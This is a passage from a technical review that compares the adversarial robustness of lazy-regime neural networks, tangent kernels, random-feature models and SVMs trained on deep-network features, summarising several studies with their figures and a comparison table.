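The theorem applies only to widths from d^2.4 to a constant times exp(d^0.24). For 784 pixels, the minimum is about 8.8 million units. If the constant is 1, the maximum is 141, and no width qualifies until d reaches about 3 million. The constant may be much larger, but the theorem is better evidence about asymptotic behavior than about networks of a practical size.

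Wang and colleagues trained networks with 1,000 to 100,000 hidden units to tell 0s from 1s in MNIST images downscaled to various sizes. All the networks had an error below 1% on unperturbed images, and the perturbation needed to make them misclassify an image shrank roughly as 1/√d, where d is the input dimension.

They then used adversarial training, moving the weights back into the lazy region after every step. With 1,000 units, robust accuracy dropped sharply to zero at a perturbation length of about 5/√d, or 0.18 for full-size images. By comparison, two images of length 1 with no ink in common are 1.41 apart, so a boundary halfway between them would be 0.71 from each.

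In the final experiment, the perturbation length stayed at 0.2, but the weights could move farther. Once each unit's weights could move by more than about 25/√m, where m is the number of units, adversarial training produced networks that projected gradient descent could not fool. With 1,000 units, that distance is 0.79, less than 3% of a weight vector's starting length. The data, architecture and training method stayed the same, so the restriction on the weights must have caused the earlier failure. Ordinary training may still not find a robust network outside the lazy region. The networks in the earlier theorems about gradient flow have weights that grow without limit, and they can be fragile too.

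The proof is also weaker evidence about kernels than it might seem. A lazy network's score is the sum of its random starting function and a kernel machine, and nearly all of the steep gradient in the proof comes from the starting function, which an ordinary kernel machine lacks. Tsilivis and Kempe's experiments are better evidence about the kernel itself because they used starting weights a hundred times smaller.

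### Two fixed-feature models compared

Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023), in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, removed the starting function by pairing hidden units that have the same weights but opposite effects on the score. They measured a model's sensitivity at a test input z as

S(z) = ‖z‖ · ‖∇f(z)‖

A perturbation 1% as long as z can change the score by about 0.01 · S(z). The scores are of order 1, so a model is robust in this sense only if S(z) does not grow with the size of the problem.

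Bubeck and Sellke showed that a model needs more than Nd parameters to smoothly fit N noisy examples with d inputs each. For the 60,000 training images in MNIST, that is about 47 million. Bombari and colleagues later asked when that many parameters are also enough, and compared two models with fixed features, both trained with squared error.

The first model computes random features φ(Vx), where V is a fixed random matrix and φ is an activation function. They proved that its sensitivity grows at least as fast as N^(1/6), however many features it has. This bound grows slowly, doubling only when the amount of data increases 64-fold. The bound is also compatible with the experiments of Yadav and colleagues, in which more random features usually helped, because sensitivity can fall towards the bound as features are added.

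The second model uses a tangent kernel with p parameters. Its sensitivity is at most of order √(Nd/p), up to a logarithmic factor, so it becomes robust with roughly as many parameters as the earlier law requires.

The theorem for random features requires the activation function φ to have a nonzero average slope for normally distributed inputs, as tanh does, while the theorem for the tangent kernel requires φ to be even (φ(−u) = φ(u)), as u² is. In simulations with 1,000 inputs, u² gave lower sensitivity than tanh in both models. For the tangent kernel, the sensitivity with tanh levelled off at a value about ten times higher, while the sensitivity with u² kept falling as the number of parameters grew. The difference was still visible on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10.

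This gives some support to the view that linearity makes models fragile, because the average slope measures the linear part of an activation function. But removing that part also limits what the models can learn. The theorems assume data centred on zero, and with an even activation function both models give x and −x the same score, so neither can represent a linear rule. Low sensitivity may therefore partly reflect this limit, and the theorems do not cover accuracy on new images.

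The tangent-kernel theorem also allows at most on the order of d hidden units, where d is the number of pixels. The model needs at least on the order of N units to be robust, where N is the number of training images, so the proof covers the robust case only when N is at most on the order of d. MNIST has 77 times as many training images as pixels.

### Kernels taken from trained networks

A network outside the lazy regime still has a tangent kernel at every moment of training, but the kernel changes as the weights do. Loo, Hasani and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training*, used this to separate learning features from fitting a classifier to them. They first trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, then froze its kernel and trained a new classifier with

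f(x) = ∇_w f(x; w_t) · (w − w_t)

where w_t are the weights at the moment of freezing. They left out the network's own score, so only its features carried over. The second stage is linear in the weights and therefore convex. The percentages are accuracies on clean images and under projected gradient descent with a max-norm budget of 4/255:

| Frozen kernel | Ordinary second stage: clean | Under attack | Adversarial second stage: clean | Under attack |
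|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the starting weights | 34.1 | 0.0 | 10.5 | 6.3 |
| After ordinary training | 85.1 | 41.4 | 84.9 | 76.2 |
| After adversarial training | 79.7 | 55.5 | 81.2 | 57.5 |

With an ordinary second stage, robust accuracy was 0%, 41.4% or 55.5%, depending on the source of the features. Ordinary adversarial training of the whole network gave 51.8%. A classifier can thus be robust because of the features it uses, even if it is not itself trained on perturbed images.

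The 41.4% is surprising because the network that supplied those features had no robust accuracy. Loo and colleagues suggest that a network's final score accumulates contributions from every kernel it passes through during training, and that the early, fragile kernels dominate. As evidence, they found that most of the fitting was over by about epoch 30, before the kernel became most robust. On this account, feature learning made the features more robust, but the network had already done most of its fitting with less robust ones.

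Attacks computed from the starting kernel did not fool the fully trained ResNets at all. But such attacks worked almost perfectly in Tsilivis and Kempe's experiments, presumably because those networks were wide enough to stay near their starting weights. Results about the starting kernel may therefore do little to explain why ordinary deep networks fail.

The high scores need checking with other attacks, because Loo and colleagues used only projected gradient descent, which they acknowledge is unproven against models of this kind. The 41.4% score also varied by almost 10 points between runs. In another test, they froze the kernel after ten epochs of adversarial training and reached 62.1% robust accuracy. When they let the kernel change slightly during the second stage, robust accuracy fell to 45.0%. Freezing the features may improve robustness that much, but such a large drop from a small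 change could also mean that the attack missed inputs that would fool the frozen model.

Tsilivis and Kempe found that adversarial training rotates the kernel quickly in the first few epochs, but increases its overall size far less than ordinary training does. It also puts more of the kernel's weight on the top 20 eigenvalues, where robust features tend to be. Both they and *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel* (2023) found that the kernel then settles down, but the latter adds that it can change again later in training.

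### An SVM on a deep network's features

The reverse hybrid trains an SVM on features from a network instead of raw pixels. Melis, Demontis and colleagues (2017), in *Is Deep Learning Safe for Robot Vision?*, tested this on the vision system of iCub, a humanoid robot that learns to recognise objects from a human teacher. A network already trained on ImageNet photographs turns each image into 4,096 features, and a separate classifier learns to recognise objects from these features. This lets the robot learn a new object without retraining the network.

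Melis and colleagues tested a linear SVM and an RBF SVM on sets of 7 and 28 household objects. They attacked the whole system by multiplying the SVM's gradient by the network's. The two SVMs lost accuracy at a similar rate as the attack's Euclidean budget grew, so the RBF kernel alone brought no clear benefit. Richardson and Weiss, by contrast, had found RBF SVMs much harder to fool than linear ones on raw pixels.

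The kernel's length scale may explain this. The shortest that Melis and colleagues tried corresponds to σ = 7.1. In a test on the training images, an adversarial change of length 10 in the pixels moved the features by an average of 2.4, which is at most about a third of σ. An RBF kernel machine can be close to linear over that distance.

Allowing the RBF SVM to reject images did help. Its score for every class falls below zero far from the training data, so the system rejected any image with no positive score. This caught altered images whose features lay in regions without training data, and accuracy fell much more slowly in most tests. A stricter threshold improved security further but rejected more unaltered images. The attack maximised one class's lead over the others, not the score that decides rejection, so an attack that targeted the threshold directly might do better.

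Larger perturbations gave altered images features like those of another class, which rejection cannot catch. The network is the cause. A random pixel change of length 10 moved its features by only 0.022, so the adversarial change was over 100 times as effective at moving them. Feature learning does not always reduce robustness this much, since Yadav and colleagues' Recursive Feature Machines kept most of the robustness of their original kernels.

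### What changed in each hybrid

| Study | Held fixed | Changed | Effect on robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsilivis and Kempe | Data, architecture, nearly fixed features | Training time | Accuracy under attack eventually fell to 0% |
| Hou and colleagues | Tangent kernel, loss, data | Stopping time | Best possible rate with early stopping; error diverged with a complete fit |
| Wang and colleagues | Data, architecture, adversarial training | How far the weights could move | From zero to complete robustness against the attack used |
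| Bombari and colleagues | Type of model, squared error, convex training | Activation function, from tanh to u² | Lower sensitivity, by about ten times for the tangent kernel |
| Loo and colleagues | Architecture, convex second stage on clean images | Source of the frozen kernel | From 0% to 41.4% after ordinary training and 55.5% after adversarial training |
| Melis and colleagues | Deep features, data | Linear SVM, RBF SVM, then rejection | Little change from the RBF kernel; a clear gain from rejection |

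Several rows still do not separate robustness from accuracy. For example, Loo and colleagues' starting kernel classified only 34.1% of clean images correctly, so its robust accuracy could not be higher than that.

A more direct test would train an RBF kernel and a tangent kernel on the same raw images, with the same loss and penalty, and compare their robustness at equal clean accuracy. Both models would have fixed features and convex training, so any difference would come from the kernels. Varying the RBF length scale would show how much of that difference depends on locality.
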